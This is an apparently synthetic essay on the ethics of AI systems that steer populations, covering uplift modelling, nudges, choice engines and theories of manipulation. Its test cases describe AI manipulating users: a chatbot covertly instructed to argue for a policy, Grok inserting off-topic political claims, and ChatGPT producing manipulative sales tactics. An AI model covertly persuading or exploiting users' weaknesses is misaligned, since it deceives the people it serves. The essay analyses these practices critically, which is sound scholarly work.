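# When AI systems steer the behaviour of whole populations, and whether they do so legitimately

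## What it means for an AI system to steer a population

An AI system steers a population when it chooses what people see or are told, based on predictions of how they will respond, to move their behaviour towards a goal that someone has set. Social media companies use such systems to order the posts in a feed, travel sites use them to decide who gets a promotion, and medical researchers have tried them on the text messages that prompt patients to take their tablets. The steerer is the body that sets the goal and runs the system, such as a company, hospital or ministry, not the software itself. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, the philosophers Benn and Lazar (2021) call much the same practice Automated Influence, which they define as using AI to collect and analyse people's data and to deliver targeted interventions meant to shape their behaviour.

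The mechanism for steering a population is fairly simple, but people disagree about when using it is legitimate. Some ask whether the people being steered end up better off. Others care more about whether the system bypassed their judgement, whether they agreed to it, or whether anyone can hold the steerer accountable.

### Predicting, informing, coercing

Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of rain, can change what they predict, because people hear them and react. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that would make the forecast wrong. Machine learning researchers call a prediction's effect on its outcome performativity. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the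 page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

None of that is steering yet, since the effect on behaviour may be a by-product of trying to be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways in which a firm can get its predictions to come out accurate. Write φ for the model the firm runs now, θ for a model it is thinking of running, and D(θ) for the way people would behave once θ was in use. The error the firm should expect after the switch is

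Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

This formula is a tautology (the first term on the right cancels against the last), but its two parts describe different activities. The firm can shrink the first term by fitting its model to people as they are, or make the bracket as negative as possible by moving people to where the model fits them better. The two researchers call the first activity learning and the second steering. Their formula assumes the firm wants only accuracy, but *Performative Power* (2022), a paper on how far a firm can move the people it makes predictions about, adds that the distinction holds for objectives in general, so profit or turnout can replace the error.

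A forecaster can steer people even when her forecast is accurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, then R(ŷ) = ŷ for at least one ŷ, which means that forecast would come true. There may be more than one such forecast. Suppose voters like to back a winner, and forecasts of 40% and 55% for some party would each come true. A forecaster who publishes 55% because she wants that party to win has steered the voters without making an error.

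To steer people is to choose a message, ranking or prompt for its expected effect on their behaviour. A clinic that posts its opening hours is simply informing people, because it would post the same hours even if nobody's behaviour changed, whereas a steerer would drop a message that didn't move the reader. Steering and informing can overlap, since a steerer's message may be true, and a lot of steering consists of deciding which truths to show to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the possibility that even accurate nutrition labels push people in a direction through the selection of what to print.

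Coercion works on a person's options. Someone who coerces attaches so heavy a cost to refusal that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to refuse. Steering, in the cases that matter here, leaves refusal cheap: the patient can delete the text, and the user can scroll past the post. (The same steerer may well hold harder powers too. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, lists pre-empting, nudging, coercing and forcing as different ways of using a single means of governing, and a platform that can rank a post low can usually delete it.)

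### How the loop runs

Scholars of regulation divide any control system into three parts: setting a standard, gathering information, and changing behaviour to meet the standard. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung applied that scheme to systems driven by personal data and observed that they run all three parts continuously, each feeding the next.

A small medical trial illustrates the loop. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 patients with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets. Twenty-nine of them also got a daily text message. The goal was adherence, which means taking medicine as prescribed. The researchers measured it as the fraction of the day's doses that the bottles had recorded. They wrote 128 messages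 that varied in five ways, such as whether they stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of skipping it, whether they reported the patient's own record over the past week, and whether they mentioned loved ones.

Each day a Microsoft program called Personalizer predicted which of these features would most improve a patient's adherence. It based its predictions on details such as the patient's age, employment and number of medicines, and on how many days had passed since each feature last appeared. The system then sent a message with the chosen features. The program used the next reading from the pill bottle as its "reward" and revised its predictions. At first it favoured warnings about missed doses, but over the months it moved towards more positive wording.

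After six months, average adherence was 74.3% among the patients who got the texts and 67.7% among those who did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The texts probably helped, but a trial of 60 patients is too small to estimate precisely by how much. The effect of personalising the texts is also unclear because the comparison group received no adherence messages, so some or all of the gain might have come from getting a daily text, whatever it said.

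To find out what a particular choice of message adds, a steerer has to estimate uplift, the difference an intervention makes to the probability that a person acts as intended. For people with characteristics x,

uplift(x) = P(acts, given x and the message) − P(acts, given x and no message).

A message's effect on whether someone acts is different from the probability that they will act. Someone who gets a flu shot every October may have a 95% chance of getting one this year, and a reminder adds almost nothing to that. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the four groups into which people are usually sorted. "Sure things" act with or without the message, "lost causes" never act, and "do-not-disturbs" act only if the steerer leaves them alone. "Persuadables" act only if the message reaches them, so they are the people a steerer wants to find.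 A system that targeted the people most likely to act would spend most of its effort on sure things.

No one can observe an individual's uplift, because the same person cannot both get the message and not get it. *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) calls this the field's main challenge. Steerers therefore compare groups. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (Sołtys and Jaroszewicz, 2018) describes the two datasets this requires, one from people who received the intervention and one from people who did not. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference in response rates among people of a given type estimates the uplift for that type. When there are several messages, the steerer can build a predictive model for each, run each new person through all the models, and send the message that scores best. *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response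 Types* (2017) describes this as perhaps the most obvious method, then presents more direct ones. A sensible steerer also keeps sending some messages at random, since otherwise it learns nothing more about the messages it has dropped.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a health service has 10,000 patients due for a vaccination and two texts to choose from: a plain reminder and a message saying that a dose is "reserved for you". Among 6,000 of the patients, the reminder raises the chance of vaccination by 3 percentage points and the "reserved" text raises it by 2. Among the other 4,000, the reminder has no effect and the "reserved" text raises the chance by 5 percentage points.

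| What the service sends | Extra vaccinations among the 6,000 | Extra vaccinations among the 4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder to everyone | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| "Reserved for you" to everyone | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| The better text for each group | 180 | 200 | 380 |

Sending everyone the best single message leads to 320 extra vaccinations, and choosing a message for each person leads to 380. Most of the benefit comes from finding a good message, and targeting adds another 60 vaccinations.

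Those 60 also depend on the service being able to tell from its records which group a patient belongs to. Each patient it wrongly places in the smaller group reduces the uplift by one point, and each it wrongly places in the larger group reduces it by five. Misplacing about 23% of each group would be enough to remove the whole advantage over the best single message.

The service also has to learn how well each text works. Suppose about half of the patients would get vaccinated anyway, and the service splits the 6,000 at random into three groups of 2,000, one for each text and one that gets no text. The standard error on the difference between the two texts is then about 1.6 points, while the true difference is 1, so the trial could not reliably show which text works better. Bringing the standard error down to half a point would take around 20,000 patients per text. A large platform could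 learn that the plain reminder works slightly better on one sort of patient, but a family doctor has too few patients to do so. This is one reason the report is about steering populations.

At the end, nobody can identify the 200 extra people in the smaller group. Two hundred is also a net figure, so the text may have persuaded 260 people and irritated 60 others into staying at home.

The system can arrive at 380 without any explanation of why either message works. Perhaps "reserved for you" makes people feel that the dose is already theirs, or makes them worry about wasting it, or just sounds more polite. The table is the same in each case, and it would be the same if no dose had been reserved for anybody and the text was a lie. Benn and Lazar note that a steerer can test messages on groups and keep the winner without drawing up a psychological profile of anyone. People may have theories,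 and Lauffenburger and colleagues took their five features from behavioural science, but the program had only patients' characteristics, message features and pill counts to go on. A steerer can therefore know quite precisely how well a message works without knowing whether it works by giving people a reason or by playing on a weakness.

The method does not depend on the goal either. Sołtys and Jaroszewicz say that the action under study may be a medical procedure or a marketing campaign. In *Uplift Modeling* (2023), Moraes, Proença and colleagues at the travel company Booking.com use the technique to select "the best treatment for each user", meaning the one that maximises a business metric. The medical word is not a coincidence, since *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) found that two research communities, one with applications such as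 personalised medicine and the other with applications such as sales promotions, had been working on the same causal problem in surprising isolation from each other. In the invented example, the health service would only have to replace the column that records vaccinations with one that records purchases of travel insurance. If it put a minus sign in front of the original goal, the same program would find the text that best keeps each patient away from the clinic.

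### Nudges, hypernudges and autonomy

The "reserved for you" text is a nudge, provided it is true. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, used it to mean a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Their usual example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

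Yeung coined "hypernudge" for nudging that is personalised and that the steerer's system continually updates from data about the person, unlike a cafeteria counter, which looks the same to everyone in the queue. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while the app suggests a new route as soon as a driver ignores the last one. She describes information flowing in three directions. A person's behaviour changes what that person sees next, the designer receives the data and can put them to other uses, and trends across the whole population change what each member sees. She also stresses that hypernudges can reach far more people, since a speed hump acts on a car or two at a time and one change at Facebook can act on millions of people at once. Yeung concludes that hypernudges are extremely potent,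 but only experiments can settle how large their effects are.

Steering includes more than nudging. A discount offered only to the customers it will sway is steering, but it isn't a nudge because it changes the price of an option. A chatbot is also steering people when it makes an argument because someone told it to win them over.

Much of the unease about AI steering concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their life by reasons and values they can recognise as their own. Yeung's model of an autonomous decision requires a competent and fully informed person to deliberate and to be able to justify the result afterwards by reasons she endorses. Most of what people do in a day would fail that demanding test even without AI. And a woman who signs up for pill reminders because she knows that she forgets is using the system to carry out her own decision. The fact that a system changed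 what someone did is therefore not enough to show that it undermined their autonomy.

### Three questions that people run together

When critics call a system manipulative they are often making three complaints at once, and the complaints can come apart.

One question about an AI system that steers a population is whether its influence is manipulation. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The main candidates are that it bypasses reason, that it relies on trickery, and that it applies pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the identification question and separates it from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong.

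Whether an act is manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. If an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where a bomb is, most people would call that manipulation and also think it justified. On one common view, the manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act, but the lives saved count for more, so the act is not wrong all things considered. An act can also be wrong without being manipulative, as when someone uses an honest, open argument to recruit people to a cruel cause.

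The remaining question is whether the steerer has the standing to exercise this power over these people. Suppose a pharmacy chain gets hold of the invented health service's patient list, sends the same texts to the same patients and produces the same 380 extra vaccinations. The messages are no more manipulative and the patients benefit just as much, yet a patient could fairly ask what business the chain had sending them. Lazar argues that those who govern people through algorithms do so properly only if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do it. Standing in this sense depends on the steerer's aims and methods as well as on who authorised it, so an answer to either of the other questions bears on it without settling it. A clear legal mandate isn't enough either, because a public health authority that has one can still lie to people. Benn and Lazar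 think the real problem with Automated Influence is its legitimacy, for reasons that belong with the argument about unaccountable power.

### Three test cases

The rival positions on steering are easiest to compare by applying them to the same three cases. All three have real counterparts, though some of the details below are stipulated to avoid complications.

The first example is a social media feed ranked for engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, replies and viewing time. The company earns money from advertising. Users know that an algorithm orders their feed but not how it weighs different factors, and nobody outside the company had a say in the goal. X has described a similar system, in which a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. Users can't reply to a post they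 never see, so for a single post the predicted response is roughly the uplift from showing it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the whole ranking keeps people on the service for longer. When X released code in January 2026, it announced that these predictions had replaced hand-engineered rules, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann said the code was "less transparent than one might initially assume". He said earlier versions had openly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's own posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. A feed may also change what its users want, and that possibility makes it hard to say whether it is serving them.

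The flu-shot message is a more detailed version of the invented health service example. Doctors have approved every text, all the texts are true, and a dose really has been set aside. A model picks the wording most likely to get each patient to book. Patients know that the service sends reminders, but not that the wording varies between patients or that a prediction about them decided which version they got. *How to design equitable digital health tools* describes a commercial version called Precision Nudging, in which an algorithm picks the messages most likely to get people to attend a mammogram or a vaccination appointment. Some evidence supports the premise that patients differ in how they respond. *Know Thy Patient, Know Thy Nudge* reports that in one large Danish trial, people with cardiovascular disease responded more strongly to flu-shot messages than people without it.

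In the last case, a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a policy. Users come for help with a budget or a cover letter, and the chatbot argues for the policy when the conversation turns to something relevant. Its arguments may be good, but users don't know that anyone chose the side beforehand. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began conspicuously inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working chatbot service and randomly divided 3,160 users among several versions of it. For eight weeks, one version had instructions to argue against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject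 could come up without arousing suspicion. The chatbot judged when a passing remark about basic income would seem natural in a conversation about rent or jobs. This was a cruder kind of prediction than an uplift model's, and no such model chose the arguments.

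## Steering justified by people's own welfare

One defence of steering is that it can leave people better off by their own standards while they stay free to refuse it. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) named this view in *Libertarian Paternalism*, a phrase they expected most economists to find contradictory. They call a policy paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. It is also libertarian if it forces nobody and leaves the other options open.

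### Framing, mistakes and open options

Thaler and Sunstein begin their argument with the director of a company cafeteria, who has discovered that customers' choices depend on the order in which she sets out the food. She has to set it out in some order. She could pick the order that she thinks would do customers the most good, pick one at random, or pick the one that would make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would argue for the second or third option.

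An employer who offers a retirement plan needs a rule for employees who never return the form. Most American workplace plans left those employees out. One study found that initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Thaler and Sunstein see no reason to call one rule meddling and the other neutral, because both affect what people do. Making everybody tick "yes" or "no" isn't neutral either, because it forces a choice that many employees would rather not make.

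The argument also assumes that people make mistakes that harm them later. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler showed employees forecasts of their retirement income under three unlabelled portfolios: their own, one based on their colleagues' average choices, and one based on the median. Only 20% preferred their own to the median one. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, calls the harms that people impose on their future selves internalities, by analogy with externalities, which are harms they impose on others. He cites a study in which car buyers were willing to pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in future fuel costs. Other studies find that buyers consider fuel costs carefully, and Sunstein accepts that anyone who relies on such a bias must first demonstrate it. He also grants that calling this a mistake assumes that a person remains the same person over time. If John next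 year is somebody else, John today may be unkind to ignore him but isn't making an error.

Lastly, steering has to be able to correct such mistakes without taking options away. Thaler and Benartzi designed a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. (They had volunteered, so the result doesn't show what the plan would do for people who didn't want it.)

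In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that the aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016) compares a good nudge to a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination that the driver has picked. The steerer claims to know better than the driver how to get there, which is paternalism about means, but the driver still chooses the ends. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, he takes the medicines, and he is glad of the texts. This is hard to object to, and the pill reminders that Lauffenburger and colleagues tested closely resemble it.

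### Choice engines

Unlike a doctor's advice to a patient she knows, a calorie label goes to everyone. Sunstein's more recent work starts from evidence that such mass nudges can fail to influence the people they are meant to help. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. In a large study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average person was willing to pay about a dollar to avoid seeing the warning. Sunstein concludes that a nudge's effect on welfare can't be inferred from its average effect on behaviour. A label could make the average diet healthier and still do harm overall if the people who changed their diets didn't need to, while those who did need to felt ashamed and changed nothing.

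Sunstein's remedy is a "choice engine", a tool, usually online, that takes information about a person and her preferences and recommends what to choose. Someone buying a car might describe her driving, budget and tastes, and get back three options marked Good, Better and Best, with running costs already counted. A chatbot could do this. Sunstein tried it with cars and dogs and was pleased with the answers. An engine could be more or less paternalistic. A mild one for retirement plans would recommend a fund, a firmer one would put extra clicks and an "are you sure?" in front of funds with high fees, and the most paternalistic kind would block them. An engine could also show its rankings with and without the cost of carbon emissions, for buyers who want to take that cost into account.

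Personalisation is meant to answer the complaint that one nudge doesn't suit everyone, because an engine can help the people who need it and leave the others alone. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) adds that personalisation lets an engine respect freedom of choice, since different people care about different things.

The answer works only if the engine personalises for the right quantity. The uplift models that steerers already use find the people whose behaviour a message will change, and those may not be the people whom the change would benefit. For a person with characteristics x, write b(x) for how much better off acting would make her and c(x) for what it costs her to get the message, including any irritation or shame. Then

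welfare gain(x) = uplift(x) × b(x) − c(x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calorie message raises the chance of a lighter meal by 10 percentage points among people who already eat well, and that the lighter meal is worth $5 to them. Among people who struggle with their weight, the message raises the chance by only 2 points, but the lighter meal is worth $200. Everyone finds the message unpleasant, which reduces their welfare by $1. On average, sending it to someone in the first group lowers welfare by 50 cents, and sending it to someone in the second raises welfare by $3. A system that targeted uplift would therefore choose the first group, although targeting welfare would mean choosing the second. Targeting welfare requires data on b(x), the value of the lighter meal to each person, which records of who responded to which message don't contain.

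Sunstein himself names several dangers of choice engines. An engine might rely on a few crude cues, such as age and income, and so repeat the faults of mass nudges. It might also be biased, since language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has identified. Above all, its designers might want customers' money or time, and could use what the engine learns about people's weaknesses to exploit them. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It listed ten tactics, including showing buyers much more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. It began and ended with ethical reminders, which a seller could easily ignore. Sunstein wants consumer protection law to deal with such exploitation, for instance by restricting hidden fees. His case for choice engines therefore applies only to those whose designers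 want what the user wants, or are compelled by law to act as if they did.

### The crowded subway car

This argument relies heavily on the claim that some framing is inevitable, but that claim is weaker than it appears to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The shove isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, people are always under some influence that has nothing to do with reasons, but that doesn't by itself entitle anyone to use such influences on purpose.

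A defender of nudges can reply that Jones meant to harm his rival, whereas the cafeteria director wants to help her customers. That is true, but her defence then rests on the good she does, and no longer on the fact that she can't avoid influencing what customers choose. That fact shows only that she can't be blamed for having some effect, so she still has to justify the one she chose.

The cafeteria example also leaves out a common option, which is to arrange the food to make the most money. Customers who suspected the director of doing this might prefer a random order.

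Much AI steering is avoidable. A health service that sends reminders has to word them somehow, but it can do so without predicting how each patient will respond to each wording. A feed has to be in some order, but it can simply show the newest posts first. A chatbot that helps with cover letters doesn't need to take a side on basic income.

### Working out what people want

If steering is justified by people's welfare, the steerer needs a way to tell what would make them better off. Economists traditionally infer this from people's choices, treating a purchase as evidence that the buyer wanted the product. Thaler and Sunstein can't do that, because they argue that biases distort choices. They look instead to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

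An AI system that learns from people's behaviour may be unable to tell whether a choice reflects bias or taste. In Sunstein's example, a car costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years, and a buyer turns it down. She may be neglecting the future, or she may dislike something about the car enough to give up $7,200 to avoid it. The system should steer her towards the car if it attributes her choice to bias, but leave her alone if it attributes it to taste. Her choice is consistent with both explanations, and collecting more choices of the same kind won't show which is right.

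Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people often have no true preferences for an analyst to find by correcting for their biases. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug, and had to say what they would sell it for, valued it at $7.12. The gap is hard to defend as rational, but it is unclear which figure is the mistake.

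Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better for him, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Correcting Joe's errors therefore might not reveal a stable preference for fruit. Infante and colleagues say that economists who assume otherwise treat a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell, an idea that no psychology supports. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges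 for the identical product.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts much of this. In an earlier exchange he had argued that one can sometimes identify a person's considered preference without supposing any inner agent. For example, if a woman cares about her health, knows what sugar does and regrets every binge, it seems safe to say that she would rather not binge. By 2022 he thought that nudging was better defended without appealing to hidden preferences. People often make up their preferences on the spot, but some rules of thumb about prudent choices still hold for most people. Moving the healthier food to the front will do little harm and probably benefit many customers, although no one can say whether it benefits any particular one.

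That seems right about cafeterias and pensions. It is less useful for choice engines, because personalisation was supposed to improve on rules of thumb about most people. It also makes "as judged by themselves" a much weaker condition, since the steerer now relies on a general view of what is good for people.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that the phrase "as judged by themselves" can be read in two ways. The first reading covers many nudges but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism. The second is more definite but applies to far fewer cases, mainly those where people recognise that they have a self-control problem. Sunstein replied that such people are common, and that he meant the phrase to constrain paternalism, not to deny it. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed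 that they did. This is weak evidence for nudging them, because his question began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small", and because someone who admits to eating too much hasn't asked her employer or her phone for help with it.

Sunstein also concedes that people's own later judgement can't always show which default is better. In one of his examples, an insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap, basic health plan, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world the default is an expensive, generous plan, and she likes that and doesn't want to switch either. Both defaults pass the test of her later judgement, so Sunstein says the steerer has to look at welfare directly, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. The test still rules out defaults that people dislike, but an AI system that can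 shape what people like can easily pass it. Counting opt-outs, which Thaler and Sunstein once suggested as a rough measure of satisfaction, would fail here too, because Mary never opts out.

*Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute's reply to Sunstein's case for choice engines, argues that years of recommendations partly shape a person's preferences. She and the engine will therefore agree more and more, and her satisfaction will look like evidence that it understood her all along. The essay goes too far when it says that the engine must be what defines the ideal, unbiased chooser. Designers write that standard, a regulator could inspect it, and a user could state her own goals before the engine recommends anything. A system that works from people's written goals is easier to justify than one that infers their goals from clicks, at least for people like Luke who know what they want.

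### Coercion as the more honest tool

The philosopher Sarah Conly accepts most of the evidence about human error and thinks Thaler and Sunstein draw too timid a conclusion from it. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she defends coercive paternalism, arguing that if people reliably choose badly by the standard of their own long-term goals, the state may remove the bad option, for example by banning cigarettes. She would allow a ban only if the activity runs against people's long-term goals and the ban works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

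Conly thinks nudging is often less honest than banning. A ban is public, so people can argue about it and vote against those who passed it. A nudge leaves the option formally available but relies on inertia or inattention to keep people from taking it, which she regards as a form of manipulation. It also fails to protect those who ignore it, who may be the ones in most danger.

The charge of dishonesty fits some nudges much better than others. Calorie labels and Save More Tomorrow work openly, and Thaler and Sunstein say that anyone who nudges people should be willing to defend the nudge publicly. The charge fits best when a system varies its wording from person to person without disclosing this, which is how AI usually steers. Legislatures can use bans instead of nudges, as Conly proposes, but a social media company or a chatbot developer has no authority to ban anything outside its own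 service. For most of those who run such systems, the alternative to a nudge is therefore to leave people alone.

Sunstein objects to coercion because people differ and a ban treats them all alike. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) says that the choice between mandates, nudges and leaving people alone depends on the facts. The welfare case for mandates is stronger where nearly everyone errs. Nudges often do better where people vary, and it makes sense to leave people alone where they vary but are well informed and unbiased.

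### How much nudges change

Experiments can test Conly's point about effectiveness. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 400 effect sizes from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by researchers' standards. But journals prefer positive results, so trials in which a nudge did nothing tend to go unpublished. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for this, and the average fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Their correction depends on assumptions about which studies are missing, so 0.04 is also imprecise, but 0.43 is almost certainly much too high.

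In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos used the full records, including failures, of two large American nudge units, teams that run trials of nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

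An effect of 1.4 percentage points is still worth having when a message costs almost nothing to send. Among a million people, it would mean 14,000 more who renew a licence or turn up for an appointment. But it doesn't justify relying on gentle messages instead of a tax or a ban where the harm is serious. Defaults can have much larger effects, as the rise in pension enrolment from 49% to 86% suggests. Part of that gain comes from people joining sooner, though, since most employees in plans with an employer contribution eventually join anyway.

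None of these averages measures the benefit of personalisation. Maier and colleagues found that effects vary a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one barely does. But this variation doesn't support choice engines, because it could come from different nudges, settings and goals and doesn't show that different people need different nudges. Showing that would require a trial comparing personalised messages with the best single message, ideally measuring whether people were better off as well as whether they complied.

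### The three cases

The flu-shot message is easy to approve on the welfare view. A flu shot is prudent for most patients, many of those who miss it never get round to booking, and anyone can ignore the text. The message is harder to approve for patients who have thought about the shot and decided against it, since the system counts it as a success if they give in. Part of the benefit also goes to the people whom a vaccinated patient doesn't infect, which may be an excellent reason to send the texts but doesn't concern the patient's own welfare. On this view, the hidden variation in wording counts against the service only if it leaves patients worse off, for example because they find out and stop trusting its messages.

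The feed is harder to justify on this view, though not impossible. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning and is tired the next day has imposed an internality on herself, yet the evening counts as a success by the measure of engagement. Another user may have spent the same hour talking with friends on the feed and be glad of it. Clicks don't distinguish these cases, so the company would need other evidence, such as asking people the next day whether they were glad of the time they spent. The company also earns more when people stay longer, so it is the kind of self-interested designer Sunstein warns about. If the feed has changed what its users like, their contentment is weaker evidence that it is good for them.

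The chatbot that secretly argues for a policy fails the ordinary form of the test, because its users wanted help with a budget and the company chose the policy goal. The company might answer that the policy would be good for them, but persuading one user hardly changes whether it passes, so she gains practically nothing from being persuaded. The company would have to appeal to everyone's welfare instead, and that would justify covert persuasion for any policy a company sincerely believed in. Sunstein wouldn't accept this, and has since proposed a right against manipulation. But if the policy really is good, and the users come to support it and are glad they do, then they are no worse off by their own later judgement. Someone who still objects to what the company did needs a reason other than welfare.

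## Steering as manipulation that undermines autonomy

One such reason is that the company interfered with how its users made up their minds. Users may be glad to support the policy and still object that someone arranged for them to support it. On this view, steering can wrong people even when it benefits them, because what matters is how it influences them. Philosophers who hold this view usually object that manipulation undermines autonomy, but they define manipulation in competing ways that lead to different conclusions about AI systems.

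### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. Someone robbed at gunpoint, for example, knows why he is handing over his wallet.

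Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence damages autonomy in two ways. It can lead a person towards ends she hasn't chosen, and it can get her to act for reasons that aren't her own. For autonomy, they require only that she could, in principle, examine her motives and endorse them, not that she reflect on every decision. This is much less demanding than Yeung's standard of a fully informed chooser who deliberates.

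Their account is strongest in cases where nobody has lied. An advertisement with a psychiatrist's contact details is harmless on a health website, where people may be looking for one. But an advertiser could show it only to people it suspects of being depressed, at the times of day when it thinks they feel worst. The words would be the same and still true, but the advertiser would be using the reader's weakness to choose when to show them, without the reader's knowledge.

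For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the person is aware of it, not on how it affects her rationality. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), illustrates this with two versions of a story about a woman who loves martinis. In the first, she shouldn't drink, and her friends parade martinis in front of her. In the second, she is planning an evening of drinking that she herself thinks unwise, and different friends post articles about alcohol and weight gain where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and doesn't drink. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated her, because she could anticipate the first group's temptation and prepare to resist it.

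That seems almost the reverse of what happened. The articles were relevant to a decision she was making and led her towards the choice her own judgement already supported. The full definition also requires that they exploit a weakness, and it is hard to see one here unless worrying about one's weight counts.

Open nagging is a harder problem for the account. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists peer pressure, guilt trips and a child nagging his parents for ice cream as everyday cases of manipulation. The parents know what the child is doing. Scholars also often cite a 1964 American campaign advertisement in which a small girl counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and its appeal to fear was obvious.

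Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the child hides nothing, and his method works because his parents have to listen to it. The same is true of an app that repeats its plea to the user every evening. Hidden influence seems to be one important form of manipulation, but Susser and colleagues' definition leaves out others.

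### Trickery, bad reasoning and indifference

Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to standards. For example, a belief should be true, guilt should fit what one has done, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, because he fills Othello with suspicions and jealousy that he knows are baseless. The account also covers the 1964 advertisement, provided its makers thought the fear was excessive.

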